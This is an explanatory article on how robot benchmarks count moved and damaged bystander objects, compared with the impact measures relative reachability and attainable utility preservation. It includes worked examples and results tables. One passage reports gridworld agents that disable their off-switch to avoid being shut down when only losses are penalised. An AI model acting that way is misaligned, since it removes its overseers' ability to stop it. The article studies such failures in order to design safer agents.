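# How counts of moved and broken objects relate to impact measures for robots

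## Side effects, and two ways to measure them

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, and it could have delivered the box without breaking anything, the broken vase is a side effect.

Researchers measure such changes in two ways. Builders of robot benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing robot control systems) increasingly report an object count, the number of objects the robot moved or damaged, excluding the one its task concerns. AI safety researchers have proposed impact measures, general formulas for how much an agent changed its environment. The two main ones, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, depend on what the agent could still reach or achieve after it acted. A count takes little work to produce, and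 anyone can check it against a video. An impact measure better reflects why people mind the damage, but it is hard to compute in anything larger than a small, simplified environment. It would therefore be convenient if the count could substitute for the measure.

### What a task reward leaves out

Side effects can result from the way designers state a task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a designer who rewards a robot only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in the path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so if the quickest route runs through it, the robot will probably knock it over, even with no malfunction. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it will cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

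The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has sockets the robot could short and walls it could damage, and nobody can list every such item in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for learning agents, treats the missing items as implicit constraints. A person who asks for the box to go from A to B also wants the robot not to scratch the furniture or bump into anyone, but rarely thinks to say so. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) recounts a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Its objective of cleaning the floor was legitimate, but it had no model of what it had run over.

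Amodei and colleagues argue that unplanned changes are more likely to make things worse than better, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They grant that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. Their argument is about averages, so any measure that penalizes change itself, including an object count, will sometimes penalize a harmless or welcome change. They also observe that side effects are similar across very different jobs. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. This similarity is the main reason to hope that one general measure could replace a separate list for every task.

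This literature gives special attention to irreversible damage because correcting an agent's reward doesn't undo it. Designers normally respond to an agent's mistake by correcting its reward and letting it try again. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward was badly specified. Even if the designers correct the reward at once, the equipment stays broken. That equipment could have made many kinds of product, so losing it hinders many objectives, quite possibly including the one the designers meant to specify.

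### The vase, the omelette and the penalised reward

Some tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, an agent must get from A to B quickly, and it will break a vase if it takes the shortest path. In the second, an agent must make an omelette. The first agent can go around the vase and arrive a little later, but the second cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible change would save the vase but also forbid the omelette.

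Their alternative is a penalty that the agent can weigh against the task. Defining it requires some terms from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot's arm is, where each glass stands and whether it is intact. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, and the model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one step, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as the agent being off for that step.

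A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step. The agent aims for a high total over time, in which a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues use 0.996 by default, so a reward twenty steps away counts for about 92% as much as an immediate one. The *value function* gives the expected discounted total from each state onwards. If the agent acts as well as possible from that state, the value is the most it can still expect to achieve. Both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation start from quantities of this kind. A *Q-function* gives the expected discounted total when the agent starts in a given state and takes a particular first action.

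With these terms, the penalised reward that the agent receives at step *t* is

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that follows, s′_{t+1} is another state with which to compare it, d is a number for how far apart they are, and β sets how heavily the difference weighs.

Some invented figures show how this separates the vase from the eggs. Suppose that reaching B gives a reward of 1, that the detour around the vase reduces the reward by 0.02, and that breaking the vase adds 0.1 to d. Suppose also that making the omelette gives a reward of 1, that breaking its eggs adds 0.3 to d, and that each penalty applies only once. With β at 1, breaking the vase brings a penalty of 0.1 and saves only 0.02, so the agent walks around it. Breaking the eggs brings a penalty of 0.3 but a reward of 1, so the agent breaks them.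 With β at 0.1, the penalty for the vase falls to 0.01 and the agent goes straight through it. With β at 5, the penalty for the eggs rises to 1.5 and the agent doesn't make the omelette. With any β between 0.2 and about 3.3, the agent avoids the vase and makes the omelette, as people want, but real tasks may not leave so wide a range.

The formula does not distinguish intended effects from side effects. It penalizes breaking the eggs as well as breaking the vase, and the robot will break the eggs only if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. An object count makes the distinction more crudely, by excluding the object that someone has named as the one the task concerns.

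Defining d requires two choices. One is the *baseline*, the state to compare the actual state with. The other is the *deviation measure*, the formula that turns the difference between them into a number. Krakovna and colleagues showed that an agent's bad incentives can come from either choice, and Turner and colleagues adopted the same division. How a designer describes the state can also matter. Amodei and colleagues remark that a spinning fan could register as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the description and the distance used. An object count also involves both choices, though its users seldom state them. If an evaluator compares each glass's position at the end of an episode with its position at the start, the starting state is the baseline, and the number of glasses that have moved more than some threshold is the deviation measure.

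### Policies with no step for weighing

The penalised reward assumes an agent that chooses its actions by their total reward. Many of the robots for which benchmarks now report object counts instead use a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this policy as π(A_t | o_t), where o_t is the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own position, and A_t is a chunk of the next several actions. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data, mainly demonstrations. Most of these policies take in only the current moment, so they have no record of the starting state that would show that a glass has moved.

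A robot that learns from demonstrations is trained to reproduce the demonstrated motion, normally with no term in the objective for what happens to the neighbouring glass. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some developers also remove the steps in which the robot stands still. The training data then contain no examples of the no-op (doing nothing), which the theory takes for granted.

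Jang and colleagues gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, for 200 episodes each. All six moved in every episode, and five each completed some task in the scene in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Two of the policies also received impossible instructions, such as painting the cabinet red. Neither ever held still, and they completed some unrequested task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes. Jang and colleagues conclude that these two policies have no way to refuse. The experiment used a single simulated kitchen layout and did not measure harm, so it gives evidence about whether the policies make any decision before acting, but not about how dangerous it is if they don't.

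Some designs do have a stage where weighing could happen, though that does not ensure it will. Kadam and Parsa describe hierarchical systems, in which one model sets subtasks and another carries them out, and models that reason in text before they act. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models that serve as planners for robots on 6,069 instructions that called for holding back, for instance because the object was missing or the request was physically impossible. The best model held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner made for robots, held back on 16.5%, though special prompting raised that to 93.6%. None of the eight kinds of instruction in the test concerned a feasible task that would break something, such as a glass, as a side effect.

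For many of these policies, then, side effects have to be weighed outside the policy, which requires measuring what the robot did. Task success is a poor measure of this. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) rescored policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke at least one safety condition in 18–28% of their episodes. These conditions cover contact force and the tilt of a held object as well as the movement of bystander objects, so the figure doesn't measure side effects alone. Task failure is just as poor a measure. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let one policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to another that had learned to suppress it. Some of the replacement policies left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the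 robot was holding. Scoring only non-completion would give them the same mark as a policy that kept hold of the bottle.

The measurement can also be used in training. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful runs by the same policy, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the policy to prefer the safe run. On average, its share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels could not have produced this change, since both runs in every pair had succeeded. A policy trained this way improves on whatever the measure rewards, so the choice of measure affects how policies behave as well as how they rank.

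### One table, three runs

An invented example shows how counts differ from impact measures. A robot has to move a mug from a table to a shelf. Near the mug are a glass and a cardboard box, and the table has a drawer. The robot puts the mug on the shelf in each of the three runs below, so all three score the same on a success test. An object counts as moved if it ends more than one centimetre from where it began.

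| Run | What else happened | Objects moved | Objects damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The glass slides 3 cm along the table | 1 | 0 |
| Q | The glass falls to the floor and breaks | 1 | 1 |
| R | The box slides 3 cm and now blocks the drawer | 1 | 0 |

None of the three runs is a disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a robot that knocks over a vase as its example of an outcome that is worse than deploying no robot but hardly catastrophic, and the broken glass is a similar case. Still, hardly anyone would call the three runs equally bad. After run P, a person can push the glass back, but will more likely leave it where it is. After run Q, the glass can't be used again. Run R damages nothing, and the box moves exactly as far as the glass did in run P, but anyone who wants something from the drawer must first move the box out of the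 way.

The count of moved objects is 1 in every run. The count of damaged objects distinguishes run Q but is the same for P and R, because the problem in run R is where the box ended up rather than any damage to it. Impact measures are instead meant to detect what has become harder or impossible to do.

The count is good enough for comparing robots if policies that disturb more objects generally have greater measured impact, even if the count and the impact measure don't agree exactly. The three runs show how even this could fail. If one policy's mishaps all resemble run P and another's all resemble run Q, the two policies can finish a benchmark with identical counts of moved objects but different measured impacts.

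## How robot benchmarks count moved and damaged objects

Most object counts come from simulators, which hold the exact position and orientation of every object at every step. To produce a count, an evaluator logs these values during the episode, excludes the objects the robot has to move, checks whether each remaining object travelled farther than a threshold distance, and turns the results into a score.

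Write x_i(0) for the position of non-target object *i* at the start of an episode and x_i(T) for its position at the end. The object's displacement is the straight-line distance between the two:

δ_i = ‖x_i(T) − x_i(0)‖

With a threshold τ, the score for the episode can take any of these forms:

N = the number of objects with δ_i > τ

D = the sum of δ_i over all non-target objects

C = 1 if N is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

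N is the number of objects moved, D is their total displacement, and C is a flag that marks the whole episode as disturbed or undisturbed. Suppose one episode ends with a single glass 60 cm from its original place, and another ends with six glasses each 10 cm from theirs. Both episodes have a D of 60 cm and a C of 1, but N is 1 in the first and 6 in the second. N does not reflect distance, so it would still be 6 if all six glasses had moved a metre.

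Benchmarks often combine the flag C with task success. If G is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails, then G(1 − C) is 1 only when the robot succeeds without disturbing anything. Its average over all episodes is the rate of success without disturbance.

### Five benchmarks and their rules

*ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested a simulated one-armed robot that had to pick up an object in a kitchen and carry it to a given point. In kitchens that were new to it, with familiar kinds of object, the robot succeeded in 68.7% of episodes. It succeeded without disturbance, meaning without hitting or moving anything else, in only 39.4% of episodes, so about 43% of its successes involved a disturbance.

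Their definition set no minimum distance for a movement to count. For the same task, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, set the minimum at about one centimetre of total displacement. They also stopped counting collisions that move nothing, such as a bump against a wall. One reason was that comparing positions takes less computation than measuring contact forces. Another was that their robot worked from its own camera view, so it had little chance of learning about contacts with no visible effect.

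Household chores often change objects in ways that distance can't measure. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) set 100 such chores, including packing lunches and cleaning carpets, and treated disruption of the scene as one aspect of efficiency. It measured how far objects moved and how the scene's *logical state* changed. The logical state is a list of facts, such as whether an apple is on the table, inside the refrigerator or cooked.

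Two benchmarks from 2026 divide the measurement further. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, by having them control a simulated human body. The body must find an object such as a sofa, walk up to it and, in about half of the 1,218 episodes, sit on it. The benchmark reports the number of displaced objects separately from the distance they travelled. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tests VLA policies on a two-armed robot in cluttered rooms, with one rule for loose objects and another for fixed furniture.

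| Source | What the score records | What it excludes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | Share of episodes that succeed without the robot colliding with or moving other objects | The object the robot carries | None stated |
| Ni and colleagues | Share of episodes that succeed with total displacement, from start to end, below the threshold | The object the robot carries | About 0.01 m, for the sum over all objects |
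| Srivastava and colleagues, kinematic disarrangement | Displacement that the agent causes, either accumulated over time or between two moments | Nothing stated | None stated |
| Srivastava and colleagues, logical disarrangement | Amount of change that the agent causes in the logical state, over the same choice of periods | Nothing stated | None stated |
| Siyao and colleagues | Average number of movable objects displaced per episode, directly or indirectly, and average distance per displaced object | Large fixtures, which cannot move | None stated |
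| Li and colleagues | Share of episodes that succeed with no object event and no furniture event | The target object | 1 cm or 0.1 radians for each object; 10 newtons, sustained, for furniture |

Ni and colleagues' 1 cm limit is stricter than RoboPRO's because it applies to the objects' total movement rather than to each object. If five objects each shift by 3 mm, RoboPRO records no object event, but the 1.5 cm total counts as a disturbance under the older rule. That rule also becomes stricter as objects are added. With fifteen bystander objects on the table, an average shift of 0.7 mm is enough to count as a disturbance.

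None of these definitions has a term for breakage. BEHAVIOR comes closest, since its list of facts includes whether an object is stained or soaked. HumanCLAW uses rigid-body physics, so a glass that falls to the floor does not break. To count damaged objects, an evaluator needs either a simulator in which things can break or a stand-in for damage, such as contact force, a fall or a large tilt. OopsieVerse, a benchmark that gives each object a health score, tracks damage directly.

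### Choosing the objects to exclude

The exclusion step is simple when a task concerns one object and the robot can reach it freely. In one ManipulaTHOR example, the robot must move a bowl to reach the tomato behind it. The task requires this move, so it is not a side effect, but the robot still fails on the success without disturbance metric. The robot can still score under the rule of Ni and colleagues if it puts the bowl back, because that rule compares only starting and final positions.

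In BEHAVIOR, an activity involves 10.5 objects on average, and the robot has to move or change many of them. Srivastava and colleagues count these objects when they measure disarrangement, but they also provide 500 demonstrations by people in virtual reality, so an evaluator can express a robot's disarrangement relative to that of a person who did the same chore. A person who packs lunches also moves the apples and the baskets, so the comparison allows for necessary movement without anyone having to list it. But it doesn't identify which objects the robot moved needlessly. A robot that left half the lunches unpacked and knocked over a vase could have the same disarrangement score as a person who did the chore properly.

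The exclusion also depends on which object the evaluator named, and the robot may take the instruction to mean a different one. Li and colleagues reworded instructions so that, for example, a request to put an apple on a plate became a longer sentence about the red fruit and the banana. For π0 and π0.5, two of the policies they tested, the share of episodes with a collision rose by 0.05, which they attribute to policies misidentifying what the instruction refers to. A robot that carefully picks up the wrong cup has moved a non-target object, so misunderstanding can raise the count as well as clumsiness.

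Scene builders can also exclude objects from the count by fixing them in place. Siyao and colleagues made tabletop items and small furniture movable but fixed beds, sofas and toilets. Depending on the model, the simulated body collided with something other than the floor in 34.5% to 51.2% of its steps, yet every model displaced fewer than two objects per episode on average. Part of the difference between these figures must come from collisions with walls and heavy furniture that can't move in the simulation.

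### Collisions in clutter

RoboPRO applies its rules to 80 tasks in an office, a study and two kitchens. Sixty tasks need a single skill, such as taking an apple out of the sink, and the other twenty need two to four in sequence. In the cluttered episodes, the robot works among 6 to 15 obstacles, such as staplers, bottles and plant pots. These stand in the space the arm sweeps through in a demonstration of the task, so the robot must avoid them.

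An *object event* occurs when any non-target object moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). A *furniture event* occurs when the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram. Furniture needs its own rule because a fixed cabinet doesn't move when a robot leans on it. Either event sets the collision flag C to 1, and the *hard success rate* is the average of G(1 − C).

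Li and colleagues trained three VLA policies (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA) on 16,000 demonstrations, half of them in clutter. They ran each policy for 20 clean and 20 cluttered episodes per task, for a total of 1,600 of each. The figures below are shares of episodes.

| Policy | Scene | Success | Hard success | Object event | Furniture event | Either event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Clean | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
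| π0 | Cluttered | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| π0.5 | Clean | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| π0.5 | Cluttered | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| X-VLA | Clean | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| X-VLA | Cluttered | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

In clutter, π0.5 succeeds in 61% of episodes but in only 48% without a collision, so about a fifth of its successes involve one. For π0 and X-VLA, the share is about 30%. The gap is wider in the larger kitchen, where X-VLA and π0.5 both succeed in 65% of cluttered episodes but in only 33% and 39% without a collision.

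The share of π0.5's episodes with an object event rises from 0.03 in clean scenes to 0.27 in cluttered ones. Clean scenes contain only furniture and the task's objects, so the robot has little to hit. The increase therefore reflects the scene as much as the policy, and counts from crowded and sparse benchmarks are not comparable, even under the same threshold.

Most of the increase in collision rate comes with the first few obstacles. Going from a clean scene to six obstacles roughly triples the rate for both π0.5 and X-VLA. The rate then rises slowly, to 0.37 and 0.38 at fifteen obstacles. Li and colleagues conclude that a few obstacles are enough to trigger most of the unsafe behaviour. Their collision flag, C, supports this for the share of episodes with a collision, but not for the amount of disturbance, because C is 1 whether the robot moves one bottle or five. The number of moved objects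 per episode could keep rising while the collision rate levels off.

Collisions in a failed episode also have no effect on hard success, because G is already 0. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark for VLA policies, sorts episodes into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. The same four shares can be calculated from RoboPRO's rates. For π0.5 in clutter, 48% of episodes are successes without a collision and 13% are successes with one, while 19% are failures with a collision and 20% are failures without. More than half of the episodes with a collision are therefore failures.

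This omission matters more in longer tasks. When π0.5 performs single-skill tasks, 9% of all episodes succeed with a collision and 10% fail with one. In tasks that chain several skills, successes with collisions stay at 9% of all episodes, but failures with collisions rise to 23%. A robot that fails to put away the groceries and knocks over a plant gets the same hard success score as one that fails without hitting anything.

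### Contact, distance and severity

Li and colleagues object that SafeLIBERO, RoboEval and VLA-Arena, three earlier robot manipulation benchmarks, rely on contact flags or counts that score a cup nudged by 2 mm the same as a cup swept off the table. Some contact is harmless and some tasks require contact, so a policy can look much more dangerous than it is.

Their own thresholds resolve only part of this objection. The 2 mm nudge no longer counts, but a cup that slides 2 cm and a cup that falls to the floor both set the flag to 1. Similarly, the rotation limit flags both a bottle that tips over, turning about 90 degrees, and a round bowl that turns 7 degrees in place, which nobody would notice.

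It helps to report how far objects moved as well as how many, although the two measures can rank robots in opposite orders. Among the nine models in HumanCLAW, Gemini-2.5 displaced 1.35 objects per episode, the second-fewest, but moved them an average of 3.03 m, the longest distance. Gemini-3.1 displaced slightly more objects, 1.50 per episode, but moved them the shortest average distance, 1.22 m.

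The average distance is also less stable than the number of displaced objects. For another model, Gemma-4-31B, the average distance was 1.86 m over the full benchmark but 9.38 m in a smaller test of 100 episodes, while the number of displaced objects changed only from 1.66 to 1.35. A few objects that travelled very far could have raised the average this much.

Both figures also depend on how long the robot is active. Qwen3.5-27B displaced the fewest objects in HumanCLAW, 0.93 per episode, but it also took the fewest steps and never completed the sitting task. Siyao and colleagues warn that low disturbance can indicate inaction rather than control. Dividing their averages by episode length supports this warning, since Qwen3.5-27B displaced about 2.5 objects per 100 steps, nearly the same as Gemini-3.1 and more than any of the other seven models.

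Other benchmarks are designed to measure severity. In SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues express each safety condition in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how quantities change over time. This lets them calculate the margin by which the robot met or violated the condition. Their Violation Severity Index reports the depth of the worst violation on a bounded scale, so it can distinguish a small push from a large one if both are below the upper bound. But because the index uses only the worst violation, an episode in which the robot pushes one glass far out of place scores the same as one in which it pushes five glasses equally far.

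*ForesightSafety-VLA* instead adds up a safety cost over the episode and also reports how long the robot was exposed to risk. However, many trivial violations can add up to the same cost as one serious violation.

These differences make it hard to compare results across benchmarks. Under RoboPRO's rules, 21–30% of successful episodes in clutter involve a collision. Fan and colleagues found that 38–56% of successful runs on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, broke at least one of their safety conditions. Their conditions cover more than collisions, and the policies and kitchens differ, so the higher figure doesn't show that those robots behaved less safely.

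Even the same rule can give different results in different simulators. Ni and colleagues retrained the original ManipulaTHOR model in a newer version of the simulator with more accurate physics. Its success rate barely changed, from 62.1% to 61.7%, but its rate of success without disturbance fell from 32.7% to 29.8%. They also changed a training setting, so the physics may not fully explain the drop.

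### Moving the threshold

The three runs with the mug show the effect of the threshold. In run P, a glass slides 3 cm. In run Q, the glass falls and breaks. In run R, a box slides 3 cm and blocks a drawer. If the table is 75 cm high and the largest piece of glass in run Q comes to rest 40 cm to one side, that piece is 85 cm from where the glass began.

| Score | Run P | Run Q | Run R |
|---|---|---|---|
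| Objects moved more than 1 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Objects moved more than 5 cm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Objects moved more than 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total displacement | 3 cm | 85 cm | 3 cm |
| Changes to facts such as "the glass is on the table" | 0 | At least 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 5 cm counts the broken glass and excludes the harmless slide, but it also excludes the blocked drawer. A threshold low enough to count the blocked drawer would also count the harmless slide. Some harmful movements are smaller than any of these thresholds. For example, a book that moves 8 mm can jam a drawer.

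The choice of threshold can also reverse a comparison between policies. For example, one policy might slide a glass 3 cm in 30 of 100 episodes, while another knocks a glass off the table in 10 of 100, with no other disturbances. At a threshold of 1 cm, the first policy moves three times as many objects as the second. At 5 cm, the first policy's count drops to 0 and the second's stays at 10. Total displacement also ranks the second policy as worse here, at 8.5 m compared with 0.9 m for the first.

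The scores of real policies can be just as sensitive to the threshold, although their ranking is not always. Ni and colleagues plotted the rate of success without disturbance against the amount of disturbance they allowed. Their best policies scored about 47% at the standard limit of one centimetre but around 80% at a limit of one metre, which is close to their success rate with no limit. In about a third of these policies' episodes, therefore, the robot succeeded but bystander objects moved between a centimetre and a metre in total. Runs P and Q both fall within that range. The ranking was more robust than the scores, since policies trained with a penalty for disturbance beat those trained on the task alone at every limit below 2.5 metres.

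If a report gives the whole curve, as Ni and colleagues do, readers can choose their own limit. But the curve can't distinguish run P from run R, because the glass and the box move exactly the same distance. Logical disarrangement distinguishes them only if the list of facts includes whether the drawer can open. Recording only whether the drawer is open or closed isn't enough, because it stays closed in both runs.

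## How relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are calculated

In run R, an impact measure can detect the blocked drawer even if nobody listed the drawer as something to check. Opening it now takes extra steps, so every state with an open drawer is harder to reach. Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both quantify this kind of loss.

### From unreachability to relative reachability

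Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E stands for the expected value, and γ_r is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1. The maximum means that the agent uses the best policy for getting to y. If y is exactly ten steps away and γ_r is 0.99, R is about 0.90. If the agent can never get to y, R is 0. When γ_r is 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y.

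The simplest deviation measure built on this is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

d_UR(s_t; s′_t) = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

Here s_t is the current state and s′_t is the baseline. If a robot slides a glass a few centimetres, it can push the glass back, so unreachability stays close to 0. If it breaks the glass, it cannot restore the baseline, so unreachability is 1.

But 1 is also the maximum, so once one broken vase has put the baseline out of reach, breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. The collision flag C has the same weakness. The problem is worst when the task itself requires something irreversible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) notes that a reward for reversibility does not distinguish between breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire. Such a reward therefore gives an agent that has to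 break eggs for an omelette no further reason to be careful.

Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach, and not only the baseline:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states and |S| is their number. For each state s, the formula calculates how reachable s is from the baseline minus how reachable it is from the current state. A positive result means s is harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. The max replaces any negative result with 0, and the sum divided by |S| gives the average loss of reachability.

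Krakovna and colleagues work through a small case with two vases and four states, where the agent can only break a vase or leave them alone. When γ_r is 1, each entry below is 1 if the agent can reach the state in that row and 0 if it can't.

| State to reach | From both intact | From vase 1 broken | From both broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
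| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline is the state with both vases intact, breaking vase 1 puts two of the four states out of reach, so RR is 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so RR is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

The max matters when the agent causes a gain as well as a loss. Suppose vase 2 would have broken anyway, and the agent saves it but breaks vase 1. One state becomes reachable and another becomes unreachable. RR is 1/4 because the gain can't cancel the loss.

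However, RR penalizes each additional broken vase less than the one before. In a room of vases that break independently, the same calculation gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2^*k* after *k* breakages, so the first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. Breaking a hundred vases scores higher than breaking ten, but by less than 0.001. RR therefore corrects the ranking that unreachability gets wrong, but an agent that has already broken several vases still has little reason to spare the next one.

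Relative reachability (RR) also depends on what the agent can do. *Be Considerate (2021)* specifies that RR measures the loss of reachability for the acting agent. If a robot pushes a glass under a sofa where its arm doesn't fit, RR counts the loss as permanent, even though a person could fetch the glass in seconds. It counts no loss when a robot blocks a drawer it could never open.

### Two ways to push a box

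The Box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows how the measures differ when a task requires moving something. A box stands between the agent and its goal on a small grid. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, so without an impact penalty it takes the shorter path. A count of moved objects is 1 for either push.

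Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum for both pushes, so the agent has no reason to take the longer path. RR is higher for the push into the corner, because that push rules out every state where the box is not in a corner.

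Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each penalty using tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores a separate value for each state and action. They trained for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The agent chose the recoverable push under all three baselines they tried when trained with RR or a version of AUP that compares states, but pushed the box into the corner under all three when trained with unreachability.

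These results use a favourable value of β, the weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent. That score reflected which push people prefer. The experiment therefore shows that RR and AUP can separate the two pushes given a good β, but not that a designer without such a score would find one. The result for unreachability is more decisive because it failed at all eight values.

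### Auxiliary rewards in place of states

AUP replaces the states in RR with a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent doesn't pursue these rewards; they serve only to detect changes in what it could achieve. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

Q_i is the Q-function for auxiliary reward i, assuming the agent does its best to earn that reward after its first action. The vertical bars denote the absolute value of the difference, so gains and losses count equally.

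The size of these totals is arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles the penalty, although the agent's options haven't changed. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scaling term, which requires the auxiliary rewards to be positive:

scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, no-op)

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty, as β does for relative reachability. A designer can instead scale by the penalty for some mild action.

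The invented figures below show the calculation for a robot with three auxiliary rewards: for having the glass on a shelf, for having the drawer open and for being at its charger. The scale is 10 + 8 + 12 = 30.

| Action | Q for the glass | Q for the drawer | Q for the charger | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock the glass to the floor | 0 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 0.33 |
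| Push the box in front of the drawer | 10 | 7.7 | 12 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Clear the way to the charger | 10 | 8 | 12.6 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 by default. At that value, the robot loses about 0.22 of reward for breaking the glass and 0.007 for blocking the drawer. It loses 0.013 for clearing the way to the charger, nearly twice as much as for blocking the drawer, although clearing the way harms nothing.

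Turner and colleagues accept drawbacks like this one because penalising gains can stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. If an agent predicts that its designers will shut it down unless it acts, disabling the switch increases the auxiliary reward it could earn compared with doing nothing, since it can't earn any once it is off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In their gridworld with an off-switch, agents using RR or a version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the agent using full AUP did not. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline, but warn that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

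AUP's penalty is small for changes that the agent can easily undo. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a limit for rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can be sure of getting from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two trips takes k steps, then the best achievable totals from the two states differ by at most

(1 − γ^*k*) / (1 − γ)

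With γ at 0.996, the largest possible total is 250. If k is 5, the limit is just under 5, or about 2% of that maximum. Moving a glass that the robot can push back in five steps therefore has little effect on any auxiliary reward. This limit doesn't apply to breaking the glass, because the robot can't undo the break.

### The common form

Krakovna and colleagues show that RR and attainable utility, their name for the version of AUP that compares states, are both *value-difference measures*:

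d_VD(s_t; s′_t) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(s′_t) − V_x(s_t))

In this formula, x ranges over a list of things worth having, V_x is how much of x the agent can get from a given state, w_x is a weight, and f converts each difference into a penalty. An object count has a similar form, so the table includes it for comparison.

| Part | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Object count |
|---|---|---|---|
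| x runs over | All possible states | Auxiliary reward functions | Non-target objects |
| V_x | Reachability of state x | Best achievable total under reward x | Position of object x |
| w_x | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of rewards | 1 |
| f | The loss, or 0 if there is a gain | The size of the change, up or down | 1 if the distance exceeds τ, otherwise 0 |

The count is not a value-difference measure, because a position isn't a value. A glass is no better or worse at 40 cm along the table than at 37 cm, and the count doesn't measure what anyone could do with the glass in either place.

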